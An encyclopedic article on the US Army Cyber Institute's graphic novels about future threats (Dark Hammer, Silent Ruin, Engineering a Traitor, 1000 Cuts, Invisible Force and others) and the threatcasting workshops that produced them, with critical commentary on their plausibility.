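# The Army Cyber Institute's Graphic Novels on Future Threats

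## From Army training comics to threatcasting workshops, up to 2017

Since 2018 the Army Cyber Institute, a research institute at the US Military Academy at West Point, has published short graphic novels about attacks that US forces and American society might face in about ten years. The futurist Brian David Johnson wrote most of them. The stories draw on workshops that the Institute runs with Arizona State University's Threatcasting Lab. In these workshops, soldiers, academics, business people and a few outsiders imagine a future attack and then work backwards to find what could prevent it. The first four titles, *Dark Hammer*, *Silent Ruin*, *Engineering a Traitor* and *11.25.27*, came out in 2018.

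Natalie Vanatta, an Army officer and Johnson's counterpart at the Institute, told IEEE Spectrum that the books were for "junior soldiers and young officers", according to WORLD's *Color of war*. Crowder (2018) explained in *Unfunny comics* that such readers might need pictures because young people tend to join the military to fight human enemies, and abstract risks do not hold their attention.

When a reporter visited in spring 2017 for CBS News' *Can this army think tank save us from a dark digital future?*, the Institute was five years old and had a staff of about 50. It studies cyber warfare but does not conduct it. Most of its research is unclassified, so it can work with universities and companies, explained Vanatta, then its deputy chief of research, who has a doctorate in applied mathematics, in LinuxInsider's *What Internet-Connected War Might Look Like*. Johnson had been Intel's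 first futurist before he moved to Arizona State. The Army Cyber Institute's *Threatcasting Report and Lab Series Envision Threats and Solutions* (2017) announced that the Lab had opened there in early 2017 and planned to hold two workshops a year for five years.

### Comics about maintenance

In *Threatcasting*, their paper on the workshop method, Vanatta and Johnson (2018) write that the Army has long used graphic novels to make intangible ideas real to its workforce. Their source is an anthology of *PS Magazine*, which was about looking after equipment.

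In the Second World War, the Army wanted soldiers to service their equipment before it broke, so it needed a magazine that could "talk to the G.I.s in their language", as the cartoonist Will Eisner put it in Flashbak's *The Will Eisner M-16 U.S. Army Rifle Maintenance Booklet, 1968*. Eisner created the strip *Joe Dope* for the magazine *Army Motors* and worked for its successor, *PS*, until 1971.

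The trouble in Vietnam was more urgent, because the M16 rifle was unreliable and many soldiers who carried it had never learned to clean it. Some had not seen one before they arrived, according to an account from the field in The National Interest's *Fact*. The Army redesigned the rifle, issued it with a cleaning kit, and commissioned Eisner to draw a 32-page comic, the Department of the Army's *The M16A1 Rifle* (1968), on how to strip and maintain it. A comic was an obvious choice of format. American Rifleman's *Speaking the G.I.'s Language* points out that the average infantryman was in his early twenties and still reading comics.

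A booklet like that teaches a procedure the Army already knows, and a soldier who follows the drawings soon finds out whether the rifle fires. With a comic about an attack in 2027, nobody knows the correct procedure, the attack may never come, and the reader has no way to test the lesson. Vanatta told IEEE Spectrum that the Army's earlier comics had helped its people with "somewhat intangible concepts", but the phrase suits the new books much better, because a fouled rifle is a tangible problem.

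Trench Art's *The U.S. Army Created a Comic Book About Being Attacked* distinguishes training aids from a comic that "aims to predict the future of warfare". The makers would dispute the word "predict", since in the Threatcasting Lab's *Science Fiction Protypes* they describe the stories as plausible futures that should get people thinking about what new technology could do to them. Vanatta told Inverse that the venture was "starting as an experiment".

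### Science fiction prototyping

Johnson introduced the storytelling method in 2010 at Intel, before the Institute existed. A new chip took seven to ten years to get from design to production, so the company had to guess what people would want from computers a decade later. His idea was to write a short story grounded in current research and examine it for faults, as engineers do with a mock-up, before anyone built the real thing.

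Johnson's version has five steps, illustrated here with a refrigerator that orders its own milk. First, the writer picks this technology and builds a world in which every kitchen has one. Second, the writer finds the point at which the technology changes something, such as the day when millions of refrigerators order at once. Third, the writer works out the consequences for people, perhaps empty shops and a warehouse worker who cannot make sense of the screen. The fourth step is a human turning point, where the worker has to decide whether to keep trusting the system. Last, the writer asks what the story has taught, which might be that people should be able to override automatic orders.

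At technology companies, Johnson used a related practice called futurecasting to look for changes coming in the near future. He worked with the US Air Force Academy to adapt it to threats, nearly a decade before 2017 according to CBS News, and called the result threatcasting.

### How a threatcasting workshop runs

Vanatta and Johnson describe a one- or two-day session that starts with research. Specialists from several fields each give a 10- to 15-minute talk, typically on video, about where their subject is heading over the next decade. The participants split into groups of three or four, which stay together throughout, and summarize the talks in numbered lists of points. For each point, they note what it could lead to and what people should do about it.

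Each group then rolls a many-sided die to pick one point from every talk, which stops people from choosing points that suit a future they already had in mind. The group has to use these points to make up a story about a named person with a family and a job, living in a specific place ten years in the future. The person experiences the attack as an "event", and the group answers workbook questions about how the person first hears of it and what they won't understand until later. The group then takes the attackers' side and works out what obstacles they face and whose help they need. Moderators go from table to table pointing out flaws in the groups' work.

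The group then works backwards from the attack to the present. It looks for gates, which are actions defenders can take to disrupt the threat, soften it or recover from it. It also looks for flags, which are irreversible events that defenders cannot control and that signal the threat is getting closer. Groups usually go through the whole exercise three or four times, rolling the dice again each time. Afterwards, the organisers look for patterns across the stories rather than treating any single story as the forecast.

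The ten-year horizon is deliberate: most participants will have a different boss and project by then, so they can stop defending their current ones. It also falls in a gap in the Army's planning, beyond the period the operational force considers but short of the long-range work at the Army's Training and Doctrine Command.

### West Point, August 2016

The Institute and Johnson held their first workshop at West Point over two days in August 2016. *A Widening Attack Plain* (Johnson, 2016) lists 25 participants, including a man from the New York Police Department, the *X-Men* writer Chris Claremont, and Bill Cheswick, who founded the Internet Mapping Project. Thirteen came from the Institute, so the group was rather less broad than the method calls for.

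One group consisted of Fernando Maymi, the Institute's deputy director, Alida Draudt, Steve Henderson and Rob Thomson. Their dice rolls gave them, among other things, devices that act on their own data, the flow of information through supply chains, and an enemy who attacks soft targets. They invented Michael Charles Hammer, a UPS warehouse manager in Brooklyn. The name evidently refers to the rapper MC Hammer, because in the workbook he "can't touch this" when the automated system shuts him out. In the finished version, "A Case of Misbehaving Appliances", he is just Mike and the year is 2025.

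Terrorists backed by a fictional state, Kraznovia, want to get a dirty bomb through the port at Red Hook, where scanners check every container for nuclear material. In the group's workbook, the scanner sits on a network with no outside connection, so the terrorists can't hack it directly. But scanners need spare parts when they break down. The terrorists pose as journalists and pay a port worker to tell them about the next failure. They have already got into the supply-chain system through a small firm in New Jersey. This access lets them watch shipments but not alter them, and they find the spare detectors in a distribution centre in Pennsylvania, waiting to be shipped.

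They then hire a network of millions of hijacked smart refrigerators and have them all order dairy products by express delivery at premium rates. The trucks' software is built to favour more profitable cargo, so it takes the dairy orders and leaves the detectors where they are. With two of its three scanners down, the port switches to inspecting a fraction of the containers by hand, which gives the bomb a 90 per cent chance of getting through. The bomb gets through but explodes too early, within a mile of Mike's workplace. Mike works out the purpose of the dairy orders shortly before he dies of radiation poisoning.

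The group's first gate was to have a person who could override the automation and enough staff to run things by hand. As a warning, they cited Delta Air Lines, whose computers had failed that same month. Another gate was a separate shipping lane for critical goods, so that milk orders could not delay a scanner part. Their flags included homes that order their own supplies and a tipping point after which nobody can return to manual methods. They also set targets for household devices to have secure protocols within four years and, within eight, for the freight system to hold back orders when it is full.

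Claremont worked with Michael McDonald of the Institute and Chris Arney of the Military Academy. Their first story, "Code Red", is about a Chicago nurse who discovers that a foreign competitor has sabotaged American insulin pumps, but gets no help from the manufacturer or the FBI. In "DetroitX", a teenager hacks the traffic lights of a company-run city so that he and his friends can race through on green. The delays spread to the freight trains, which crash after speeding up to make up the lost time. The groups plainly used the worksheet categories loosely, since the first flag listed for DetroitX is "Teenagers", which is not an irreversible event.

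The organisers drew two threats and two lines of action from fourteen stories. The "widening attack plain" of the title is Johnson's name for the spread of cyber attacks from data theft to people's social lives, physical systems such as power grids, and finally violence, often with several of these in one operation. Mike's story illustrates the threat that the report sums up as "efficiency is easy to hack". An attacker who knows what a system is optimising can make it do the damage by itself. The other threat, the "war on reality", is false data that automated systems act on before anyone has checked it. This had already happened in 2013, when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported an attack on the White House, and US shares briefly lost $136 billion in value.

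Johnson calls for international norms, including minimum security standards for technology. He also calls for acknowledging that the Army cannot defend against most of these threats, an unusual position in a report for the Army. He writes that the Army and the Defense Department have "very little role to play" against attacks that work through people's social lives, and that in many cases it would be wrong for them to step in. Much of what he proposes for the Army is therefore persuading people and bringing them together, through measures such as national cyber drills and a shared bulletin board where the public could report threats.

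### The sceptics

Two security specialists told CBS News they doubted the method. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, approved of the Institute's mission. But he said his industry had been talking about a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" for 25 years and it had never happened, while people went on ignoring real data thefts in favour of "the sexy new ones that may never come". Chase Cunningham, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said forecasting more than a couple of years ahead was "like throwing darts at a wall" because threats change too fast.

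Vanatta and Johnson replied that threatcasting is nothing like gazing into a crystal ball. They revise their future scenarios as events occur and as expected markers appear or fail to appear. Johnson said the aim is to start taking action.

This answers Cunningham's objection better than Alperovitch's. Someone who keeps revising fourteen possible futures can get some of them wrong. Alperovitch's complaint was about attention, and the best reply is in the 2016 workbooks, where quite lurid stories often end in dull advice. In "Turning Off the Lights", attackers reach a power plant through an employee's home computer, and the gates are two-factor authentication, a divided network and secure remote access, all of which would also help against ordinary break-ins. In *Envisioning the Future to Empower Action*, Vanatta (2017) admits that engineers may find such solutions "common sense", but writes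 that the stories are there to educate everyone else.

It is harder to see what would count as a failure. The 90 per cent in Mike's story covers only the last step in a long sequence, and the report gives no figure for the other steps. Vanatta and Johnson suggest that if a flag does not appear on time, something is wrong with the future it belongs to. The flags of 2016 are poorly suited to this check. One was the use of robots to kill, but police in Dallas had already killed a man with a robot in July, before the workshop met. Another was a global recession, from which one could infer almost nothing about refrigerators. Vanatta and Johnson are also not consistently modest about prediction. In the same paper where they say threatcasting is not a crystal ball, they suggest that in 1935 it could have come closer than most methods to foreseeing Hiroshima, a claim that nobody can test.

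### From report to comic

At the second workshop, held in Tempe, Arizona, in May 2017, 47 participants produced 22 futures. The main subject was artificial intelligence, and the Threatcasting Lab's *Threatcasting West, 2017* (2017) lists among the workshop's inputs a TED talk by the writer Sam Harris on whether people can build AI without losing control of it. Four researchers then spent 30 days reviewing the results separately, so that no dominant personality could sway the rest, before meeting for a day to agree on the main threats.

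One of these was the use of AI to watch people and coerce them. More than ten of the workshop's stories dealt with it in some form, but according to Vanatta and Johnson, they had only indirect ties to military situations and failed to engage many senior leaders. Those leaders also might not have the time or desire to read a technical report. So the two kept the threat, dropped the participants' characters and wrote a new four-page story about an Army captain, which became *Engineering a Traitor*.

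## The first four stories, 2018

*Engineering a Traitor* came out alongside three other stories, and all four have the same format. Each booklet is ten or eleven pages long, and only about half of it is comic. It opens with a standard paragraph about science fiction prototypes, a foreword by Vanatta, and a disclaimer that the views are the author's and not the Army's. A short prose introduction then describes the plot, sometimes including the ending. The comic follows, and after it a quotation from an expert and an afterword made up mostly of questions.

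Giving away the ending suits a discussion exercise. In Scott's *These Army Graphic Novels Predict the Future of Cyber Warfare*, Johnson dismisses the worry that comics will make serious threats look like fantasy, arguing that the text before and after each story sets an educational tone.

Sandy Winkelman was the creative director. Matt Haley drew Johnson's *Dark Hammer*, Don Hudson and Kinsun Loh drew *Silent Ruin*, and Steve Buccellato drew *Engineering a Traitor*. Riccardo Burchielli drew *11.25.2027* (*11.25.27* for short) with Hudson and Haley.

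### Dark Hammer

*Dark Hammer* takes place in 2027 on the Han Chiu Peninsula, where an enemy attacks the city of Karta and quickly takes the east. American troops and their West Han Chiu allies hold the west bank of the Tan River, but reinforcements won't arrive in time and a ground battle will kill many people. *To Illustrate the Dangers of Cyberwarfare, the Army Is Turning to Sci-Fi*, an article in IEEE Spectrum, describes the cover as looking at first glance like that of any other science fiction comic, with a drone flying over a river and burning buildings.

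A Lieutenant Reed pushes through the enemy lines with support from the Dark Hammer, an offensive cyber weapon. According to the afterword, this worked because the Army had developed cyber capabilities to fit the plan for the ground attack, could fight in the air, on the ground and in cyberspace at once, and had defended its own network so the enemy could not respond with the same kind of attack.

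Much of the afterword is about who can authorize which weapons. A platoon leader can order mortar fire, but a Hellfire missile may need approval from higher up the chain of command. The Institute writes that cyber weapons work similarly, and that the Army needs to think about what authorities its forces should have. It doesn't say which level of command Dark Hammer belongs to.

There is a case for letting junior officers decide when to launch a cyberattack. As Breaking Defense pointed out in *Russian Robots Attack! West Point Comic's (Plausible) Future War* (2018), hacking a tank is only really useful if you attack immediately, before the other side can fix it. Reed is the one who knows when that moment has come. But after an attack the enemy can fix the vulnerability it exploited, so a lieutenant might use up in one assault a hack that a general was saving for later.

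The answer also depends on how much harm the weapon does, and the booklet is inconsistent about this. The afterword describes cyber as a "scalable, non-lethal effect". Just before that, the booklet quotes George Cybenko of Dartmouth College, who expects bytes to be "just as deadly" as bullets in the near future. If Cybenko is right, the Hellfire is the better comparison, and the decision should probably be made at a higher level.

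The remaining questions are how to teach ordinary soldiers what cyber weapons can do and how their everyday habits at their home base affect the Army's defences.

### Silent Ruin

The Americans fare much worse in *Silent Ruin*. In the second edition, Yugaria and Novistrana unite in 2027 after years of negotiations, which crosses a red line for Razkavia. Razkavia masses "peacekeeping forces" for a snap exercise while NATO troops train across the border. The war starts when autonomous robotic forces from both sides deviate from their submitted plans, meet, and open fire.

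Razkavian drones then bring down the American observation drones with electronic warfare, which means jamming or disabling an opponent's radios, sensors and navigation. The Americans can no longer see the front line, so they send crewed tanks to look. The crew that gets the order has just been there and complains about going again. Another soldier is counting the fourteen hours until a weekend pass.

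After the drones are blinded, Razkavia's cyber command disables the tanks while their crews are unaware. It exploits a vulnerability left by a faulty patch to NATO's Blue Force Tracking System, which shows commanders where friendly units are. The vulnerability is in every tank that missed its maintenance before the deployment. When the crews try to fight, their thermal sights wash out and a gun won't fire at a target at close range. One tank goes in circles, and another flips over with its crew trapped inside. Robot tanks slam into what is left, the company commander stops answering the radio, and in the last panel Razkavian forces converge on the US consulate.

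Johnson puts the faulty patch in a footnote to one of the panels, although the whole defeat depends on it. The patch also makes *Silent Ruin* more like the Army's old maintenance comics than it looks. The afterword begins with the ways M1A1 tanks already break down, and readers are then asked whether they are doing their part to protect their digital systems. A tank crew can do part of this by making sure its tank gets maintenance, but it can't tell a good patch from a bad one.

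The defeat was deliberate, because Vanatta wanted soldiers to ask what would happen if the US stopped winning. "We have always been the victor," she told IEEE Spectrum, in remarks that WORLD reprinted. She thought cyber weapons might change that because they give weaker adversaries a cheaper way to compete. In her foreword she recalls that the US military innovated on small budgets in the 1920s and 1930s, with large effects in the Second World War, and asks what would happen if its adversaries had learned from that example.

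Johnson said that he and his colleagues had worked with experts on everything from how the tanks look to how the attacks might happen. Breaking Defense still found problems with the comic, which doesn't explain what happened to NATO's satellites, high-altitude drones and crewed aircraft. The tank crews don't open their hatches to look around, and they advance with no infantry except two men in exoskeletons in the corner of a panel.

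Samuel Bendett, an analyst at the research organisation CNA, said that Russia was years away from ground robots that could take on an Abrams tank. Most of its robots carried guns of 30 mm or less, while a tank's cannon is 120 mm or more. He still thought the general sequence was plausible, with an electronic and cyber attack followed by expendable robots. I think the sequence matters more than the guns, since the robots in the story only have to beat tanks that can't shoot back. Rickey Smith, a senior civilian at the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, said that even poor robots are useful in an opening attack, because a defender who destroys one probably gives away a position.

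A retired Army officer raised a more damaging objection, agreeing that the attack was probably possible but thinking it a waste of effort, because tanks connect only to secure networks while civilian infrastructure is always on the internet. The officer said that knocking out Germany's rail scheduling for a week would hurt far more, because the tanks would never arrive.

### 11.25.2027

*11.25.2027*, named for the date of Thanksgiving that year, is about an attack on the Army's ability to move its equipment. According to the Threatcasting Lab's summary, a shipment from Fort Lewis, an Army base in Washington State, is two days late, so a Lieutenant Jenkins has to spend the holiday at the docks supervising the loading with a skeleton crew. One of them tweets about getting some turkey at last, with the hashtag "#hatemylife", and then the attack starts.

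The tweet contains no secrets, but anyone watching the port could learn from it that the delayed cargo was there and the work was nearly over, on a day when few people were around to notice a problem. According to Crowder, the attackers are terrorists who have infiltrated the military's logistics systems.

The foreword to Johnson's *11.25.2027* (2018) is about the machines rather than the tweet. Robots and algorithms run the supply chain "hyper-efficiently" while Americans eat or nap, and the reader has to consider whether these systems are secure and what safeguards they have. The same worry about efficiency came up at the 2016 workshop, where the example was a civilian warehouse rather than a military port. In his report on that workshop, Johnson complained that many such systems had not been designated as critical, so they lacked the back-ups and security of the power grid.

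Sharon Rice of the supply-chain association APICS, one of the speakers in 2016, had also explained why these systems are hard to protect. Every chain has weak links, usually at its edges, and one small family firm can bring down an otherwise secure network. Her example was the retailer Target, which hackers had entered through a heating and air-conditioning subcontractor. In *11.25.2027* a bored soldier with a phone is another weak link, which better software would not fix.

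### Engineering a Traitor

In 2027, Captain Jake Roberts is working in Texas as an officer in the Army's Corps of Engineers. He has always wanted to serve his country, and was the only student in his college engineering programme to become an officer in the Corps. Over a year, an enemy uses AI to turn him into a weapon.

The attack begins with surveillance. The comic's introduction gives little detail on how the attackers chose Roberts, but *The New Dogs of War* (Johnson, Vanatta and colleagues, 2017), the report on the 2017 workshop, describes how such a search could work. An AI combines a person's social media, medical records, location data, security-camera footage and public records into a single profile. It can do this for everyone in an organisation, and for their families, until it finds someone vulnerable. This kind of surveillance is not new, but AI makes it practical to use on a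 great many people.

As Scott tells the story, the attackers then select the news Roberts sees to make him feel hopeless, and they hijack his relatives' social media accounts to drive him away from the people closest to him. Colleagues at his field office also exclude him and secretly bully him, and he gradually loses trust in his commanding officer.

By now Roberts is frustrated and alone, and he confides security information to a "friend" he has made online. This gives the attackers the access they wanted. In Johnson's introduction, Roberts also hooks a small device into the maintenance system of a smart building when he reaches his breaking point.

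Once they have what they need, the attackers alter Roberts's social media to make him look like a radicalised terrorist. Undetected missiles hit Houston and kill thousands of civilians. Congress investigates, and Roberts is remembered as a traitor, though he never understood what he was part of.

In the usual picture of an insider threat, the danger starts with the insider. Someone has a grievance, a debt or a cause, and colleagues who know the warning signs can report it in time. Vanatta writes in the foreword that service members already train to spot such signs, but that recruitment and radicalisation may look different as technology changes. Roberts does have a grievance, and an alert colleague might well notice it. The trouble is that the enemy made the grievance, and afterwards planted the evidence to go with it. Investigators who rely on the usual picture will find everything they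 expect, convict Roberts and stop looking. (The Institute went back to more familiar ground in a later story, *Insider Threat*, where a serviceman watches a colleague behave erratically.)

The comic's introduction uses the workshop report's phrase "surveillance and coercion", but "coercion" doesn't quite describe what happens to Roberts. It fits another story in Johnson and colleagues' report, about Harriet Downs, a programmer at Goldman Sachs. A stranger on a train shows her a compromising video and demands that she insert code into the bank's trading software. Downs knows that someone is forcing her, so she could in principle go to the police or her employer. The report recommends that companies have whistleblower programmes that protect people from blackmail. Roberts has nobody to report, because as far as he knows, his family has grown cold towards him and his colleagues dislike him.

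His situation is more like that of Ba Wei, a Chinese student in Oregon in the same report. Software deletes her texts and disables her phone contacts to isolate her from her American friends, and she starts to wonder whether it has manipulated her all her life. She at least notices that something is wrong with her accounts.

The plot's slowness also comes from the workshop. Johnson and colleagues noticed that the attackers in many of the 2017 stories took a long time to prepare, and that nobody had invented quick weapons such as "wifi guns" or "data grenades". They wondered whether only slow, well-hidden attacks would succeed in a world full of sensors. Vanatta likewise warns in the foreword of influence operations that start years before the first shot. She adds that "the attack plain is widening", a phrase from the 2016 workshop, and that enemies may combine cyber and physical attacks.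 Roberts's story includes most of that range, from false messages on a phone to missiles on a city.

Some steps in the plot are much less plausible than others. It is easy to imagine attackers steering a lonely man's news feed or impersonating his sister. It is harder to imagine them getting an office full of people to shun him, unless they are manipulating his coworkers as well. The step from a device in a building's maintenance system to an undetected missile attack is harder still, and the introduction presents that step as a question to the reader. Breaking in through the maintenance system is plausible enough, given what happened to Target, but it doesn't explain the missile attack.

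The expert quotation is from Brad Millick, the Defense Department's director for insider threat, who says that technology lets one employee do great damage with little effort. Some of the questions that follow in the afterword are about evidence: do you trust everything that arrives on your devices, and do you let "1s and 0s" shape your sense of reality more than your five senses do? Others are about support, such as where you turn when life is going badly. The two are connected because the attackers got at Roberts through his sources of support. Telling him to contact his family online would have put him in touch with the enemy. A visit home might have exposed the whole scheme, or at least the part that involved his relatives.

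The afterword ends by extending the problem to under-trained, accident-prone, negligent and overwhelmed personnel, and to badly managed contractors. Roberts is a poor example of any of these. Telling officers that more and more people may be insider threats also carries a risk. A commander who responded by treating subordinates with suspicion would be helping attackers, who were able to use Roberts because he felt shut out and had stopped trusting his superior. The question about making soldiers more resilient is more useful.

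### The two editions

The first edition of *Silent Ruin* used real countries rather than Yugaria, Novistrana and Razkavia. In it, Romania and Moldova unite, and Russia, which has had troops in Moldova's breakaway region of Transdniester since 1992, goes to war over it. Breaking Defense took the map to suggest that this future Russia had also occupied western Ukraine. At the end, Russian troops storm the American diplomatic compound in Chisinau, the Moldovan capital.

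This attracted attention in the region in April 2018. The American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported on the comic and asked the Institute about it. On 5 April, Marica relayed the story to Romanian readers in *Romania's union with Moldova, part of scenario studied at West Point military academy* (2018). Union with Moldova was a real political question in Romania, where members of parliament had discussed it at a joint sitting.

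The Institute's spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Terrence Kelley, told RFE/RL that Johnson had invented the union "merely to dramatize the storyline". He said the Institute had wanted some realism based on actual tensions, but that the Army and the US government neither advocated nor opposed a union, which was for the people of the two countries to decide. Vanatta said the locations could just as easily have been any city or democratic nation facing an outside threat.

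The second edition, also from 2018, keeps the plot but changes the names, without a note explaining why. The relettering seems to have been hasty, since one caption has "Razkzvia" and another "Razkzvian". The second edition also omits a sentence about encouraging individual action and new research, which Trench Art quotes from the front of the first edition. West Point's online catalogue now lists *Silent Ruin* with the invented countries.

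*Dark Hammer* probably went through the same change. RFE/RL wrote that one of the four stories showed a near-nuclear confrontation with North Korea, and none of the other three fits that description. The second edition kept Houston's name, but its Han Chiu Peninsula, with an ally called West Han Chiu, looks like Korea with north and south changed to east and west.

Press accounts of Jake Roberts also differ. Scott calls him Jay and says he is a former officer and the attackers are a militia. In WORLD he is an Army officer and the attackers are foreign agents. Both writers evidently worked from the first versions of the comics, since both articles have Russia as the enemy in *Silent Ruin*. Changes between editions therefore don't explain why the two articles disagree. "Jay" may have been the original name or a slip. Vanatta and Johnson's paper on threatcasting supports WORLD on his rank, since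 it describes the main character as an Army captain. The second edition's afterword calls the attackers only "the enemy".

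## Later stories, from late 2018 to 2026

Four more stories have a first-edition date of 2018. Johnson wrote them all in the same short format, but their threats are closer to home. The Army presented them in *New graphic novellas to educate Soldiers, families on future cyber threats* (2019). The title's mention of families especially suits *1000 Cuts*, in which the enemy targets soldiers through the people they live with.

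### 1000 Cuts

Johnson's *1000 Cuts* is about an American unit on a UN peacekeeping mission in a region where criminal groups are fighting over cobalt mines. One group wants to attack the unit's base. It prepares by targeting the soldiers one at a time, using leaked personal information, insecure household devices and the soldiers' carelessness about what they reveal.

The story opens with a soldier on guard who has at least four more hours to go because the southern entrance needs more people. Julie keeps sending messages from home. The bank has told her that the automatic mortgage payments stopped four months ago, and it is threatening foreclosure. The soldier knows nothing about this and asks a colleague for a moment to deal with it, and the colleague agrees.

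Another soldier, about to deploy, stops at the doctor's for a blood test that should take a few minutes on a new machine. The white cell count is high, so the doctor wants more tests. The soldier and their partner still have to arrange a power of attorney and renew an ID card before the deployment. Then an automated system at the doctor's office calls to ask for an MRI scan, and neither of them knows what that means. Readers have to infer that someone has tampered with the results.

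Back on the mission, Major Claudia Garcia hears from her mother's care home that it has stopped receiving payments, after two years without trouble. She asks a colleague, Hank, to cover for her while she calls to find out why. On the 28th of the previous month, someone used a public computer to change the routing number, which identifies the bank. They answered every security question correctly, so the records attribute the change to Garcia.

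The worst news comes in a Red Cross message, the usual way to tell deployed soldiers about a family emergency. A major's children are in protective services, and the major wants to know how to get home. By now the base is short of people, and those left are distracted. Attackers easily breach the front gate, and a four-hour gun battle follows. Afterwards the attackers say the defences were weaker than they had thought, and decide to increase their activity in the south-western United States to "see what happens".

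Nobody in the story hacks a military system. Each soldier has a problem that a few phone calls might solve, and the colleagues who cover for them are behaving decently. A commander who saw only one case would be right to give the soldier some time. Somebody would have to count the cases across the whole unit to recognise an attack, and nobody in the comic has that job.

The comic shows only a handful of households, too few to empty a well-run guard roster. The attackers would need to hit dozens of people in the same few days. They could probably automate much of that, but they would also have to time it well, and a bank is unlikely to stay silent through four months of missed mortgage payments.

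In the afterword, the Institute asks how organisations can educate their members to prevent such attacks. Training would have done little for Garcia, whose payments depended on security questions that a stranger could answer, a weakness that banks would have to fix. The attackers in this story want soldiers to be in touch with home, preferably during their shifts, whereas the enemy in *Engineering a Traitor* had to cut a soldier off from his family.

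### Insider Threat, Quantum Winter and Hero

Johnson's *Insider Threat* is mostly one conversation, in which Jeff, a serviceman, tells Lisa that he is worried about a man named Ritter. The two men met at Jeff's daughter's soccer games, where Ritter was friendly and offered him beer. Then Ritter's wife stopped coming, and people said she had had an affair. Jeff saw odd posts from Ritter but kept quiet to give him privacy.

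Some months later, Ritter served as a medic while Jeff's squad trained for a competition. During a break, Jeff saw him walking between the water fountains and a fire hydrant as if he were tracing a pattern. Jeff contacted Ritter's captain, who attributed the behavior to a missed promotion. In December, Jeff saw Ritter walk the same pattern at the reservoir. Now Jeff has read that hackers broke into the local water authority, which controls the base's water supply. Lisa calls his conclusion "a pretty big leap" and asks whether he is OK, and the comic ends there.

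Johnson's introduction describes Ritter as plotting to cripple or contaminate the base's water, but the afterword suggests Jeff may have misread him. The afterword's version is better, because everything Jeff saw also fits a man whose marriage and career are going badly, and only Jeff's worry connects Ritter with the hack. The Institute wants readers to consider how the military can encourage people to report suspicious behaviour without making everyone distrust each other. One answer is that Jeff could have talked to Ritter a year earlier, when he saw the posts, which would have been right whether Ritter was dangerous or just miserable.

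In Johnson's *Quantum Winter*, an enemy has built a powerful quantum computer before the United States expected anyone to. The computer can break the encryption that protects military secrets and bank accounts. Attacks on the power grid cause rolling brownouts, and "Bank Hack Riots" have put the cities in lockdown. A team of soldiers has failed to take down communications towers and is hiding in an old bunker with a man who is bleeding to death. They are afraid to call for help because the enemy could locate them. One of them has turned on a screen and swears he didn't contact any network. Then they hear a volunteer rescue squad on the radio, two miles away, and decide to run for it without answering.

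This is a poor illustration of what a quantum computer would change. Armies have located people by their radio signals for a century, and attackers can bring down a grid without breaking its encryption. The code-breaking matters most to the banks, which the comic doesn't show. The ending is more relevant. The rescue squad announces over an open radio that the enemy can't locate it, and the team believes this. But an enemy that can break encryption may also be able to forge the digital signatures that prove who sent a message. The announcement could be a trap, though nothing in the comic suggests that Johnson meant it as one.

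The afterword describes a race in which the first country to get a quantum computer could dominate the others. It also calls for "quantum proof" encryption, which makes the race matter less because it runs on ordinary computers. A country that adopted it in time could lose the race and still protect its new messages, although the winner might read older messages it had recorded.

Johnson's *Hero* is more cheerful. In 2028, the world is worried about chemical attacks and a rumoured summit. A miniature autonomous robot gets past security into a place where people are eating, listens to their conversations, identifies a suspect, sends its findings and leaves. An anonymous tip to Interpol leads to arrests, and the summit opens safely at a new location.

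The other customers are also talking about the summit and chemical weapons, because both are in the news, so the robot has to listen to many innocent people to find one guilty person. In the afterword, the Institute asks whether the definition of privacy should change to suit such machines, and whether a prosecutor could call the robot to the stand. If the anonymous tip came from the robot's operators, as the story implies, they avoided the second question by hiding the source of the evidence, and a court might never learn that the robot was in the room.

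### Invisible Force

*Invisible Force*, published in July 2020, is much longer, at 71 pages, and combines a comic with essays. West Point's catalogue credits August Cole and Peter Singer (2020) rather than Johnson. The story is set in 2030, when famine, war and climate change are driving people out of poorer countries. It is about information warfare, the use of true or false information to change what an opponent's soldiers or public believe and do.

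The research behind it came from three workshops, which Johnson, Draudt and colleagues (2020) describe in *Information Warfare and the Future of Conflict*. The participants included two people from the advertising agency Wieden+Kennedy and one from the Secret Service. The first workshop produced the idea of an "information disorder machine", an automated system that tailors messages to individuals, as an advertiser would, but across a whole population, and adjusts them as people react. Its purpose resembles what Soviet thinkers called reflexive control, which means feeding opponents information that leads them to make, apparently freely, the choice you want.

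Johnson and colleagues include a short prose story, also called "Invisible Force", that shows such a campaign against a UN mission in North Africa. It begins with posts that seem to come from local civilians. Deepfakes, which are realistic videos fabricated with AI, show UN troops, most of them American, destroying holy sites and abusing prisoners. A rumour also spreads that aid workers are giving children cancer through vaccines. Two friends who have seen all this decide they have to do something, and an armed crowd gathers outside the UN base. Meanwhile, an American podcaster with more than a million listeners asks why the United States is still involved with the UN.

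Inside the base, software shows Major Diego Garcia that the posts are fake. He is still trying to find out how they spread when the crowd stops shooting into the air. A rocket hits the room and kills him and two other officers.

In the graphic novel, a fictional state called Donovia targets a refugee camp where a virus has broken out. Donovia spreads rumours that the vaccines are poisoned and makes deepfakes of things that never happened, according to Army Times' *Invisible Force graphic novel shows the possible future of cyber warfare* (2020). The vaccine rumour is the cleverest part of the campaign because aid workers respond to an outbreak by vaccinating more people, which looks like more poisoning to anyone who believes the rumour. The deepfakes then show frightened people events that look real.

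Major Jessica Dawson, an assistant professor at the Institute who advised on the book, told Army Times that nobody can take trust for granted. "It requires work and it requires repair and it requires constant maintenance," she said. Garcia's death in the prose story supports her view. He knows the videos are fake, but the crowd has no reason to believe an American officer who says so. Better software for spotting deepfakes wouldn't have helped. The mission would have needed people outside the gate who already trusted it. Trust is harder to maintain than an M16, because soldiers may not find out that it has failed until they need it.

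A French journal article, also titled *Invisible Force*, calls the book "institutional science fiction" and treats it as part of a growing use of the genre for military propaganda. France does this too, with a "Red Team" of science fiction writers working for its army. The word "propaganda" is awkward for a book that warns people about manipulation. According to Stars and Stripes (2022), Dawson has argued that political campaigns and military information operations use the same methods and differ only in who targets whom. In the Institute's favour, it puts its name on the book, so readers know who is trying to persuade them.

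### Three more books

The Institute later advertised for a contractor to make three more books. Inside Defense dates the notice to 24 January and quotes its aim of getting the Army, NATO and others to talk about future threats. According to the Information Professionals Association's *Army Cyber Institute Employs Comic Books to Promote Discourse*, the order was for one graphic novel on information warfare and two graphic novellas on weapons of mass destruction. The books were to support Army Cyber Command, which was becoming an information warfare command, as well as the Army's education about insider threats and some NATO research. The notice was probably from 2022, because two books that fit the order came out in 2023, and it would have been hard to hire a team and finish both within months of a January 2023 notice.

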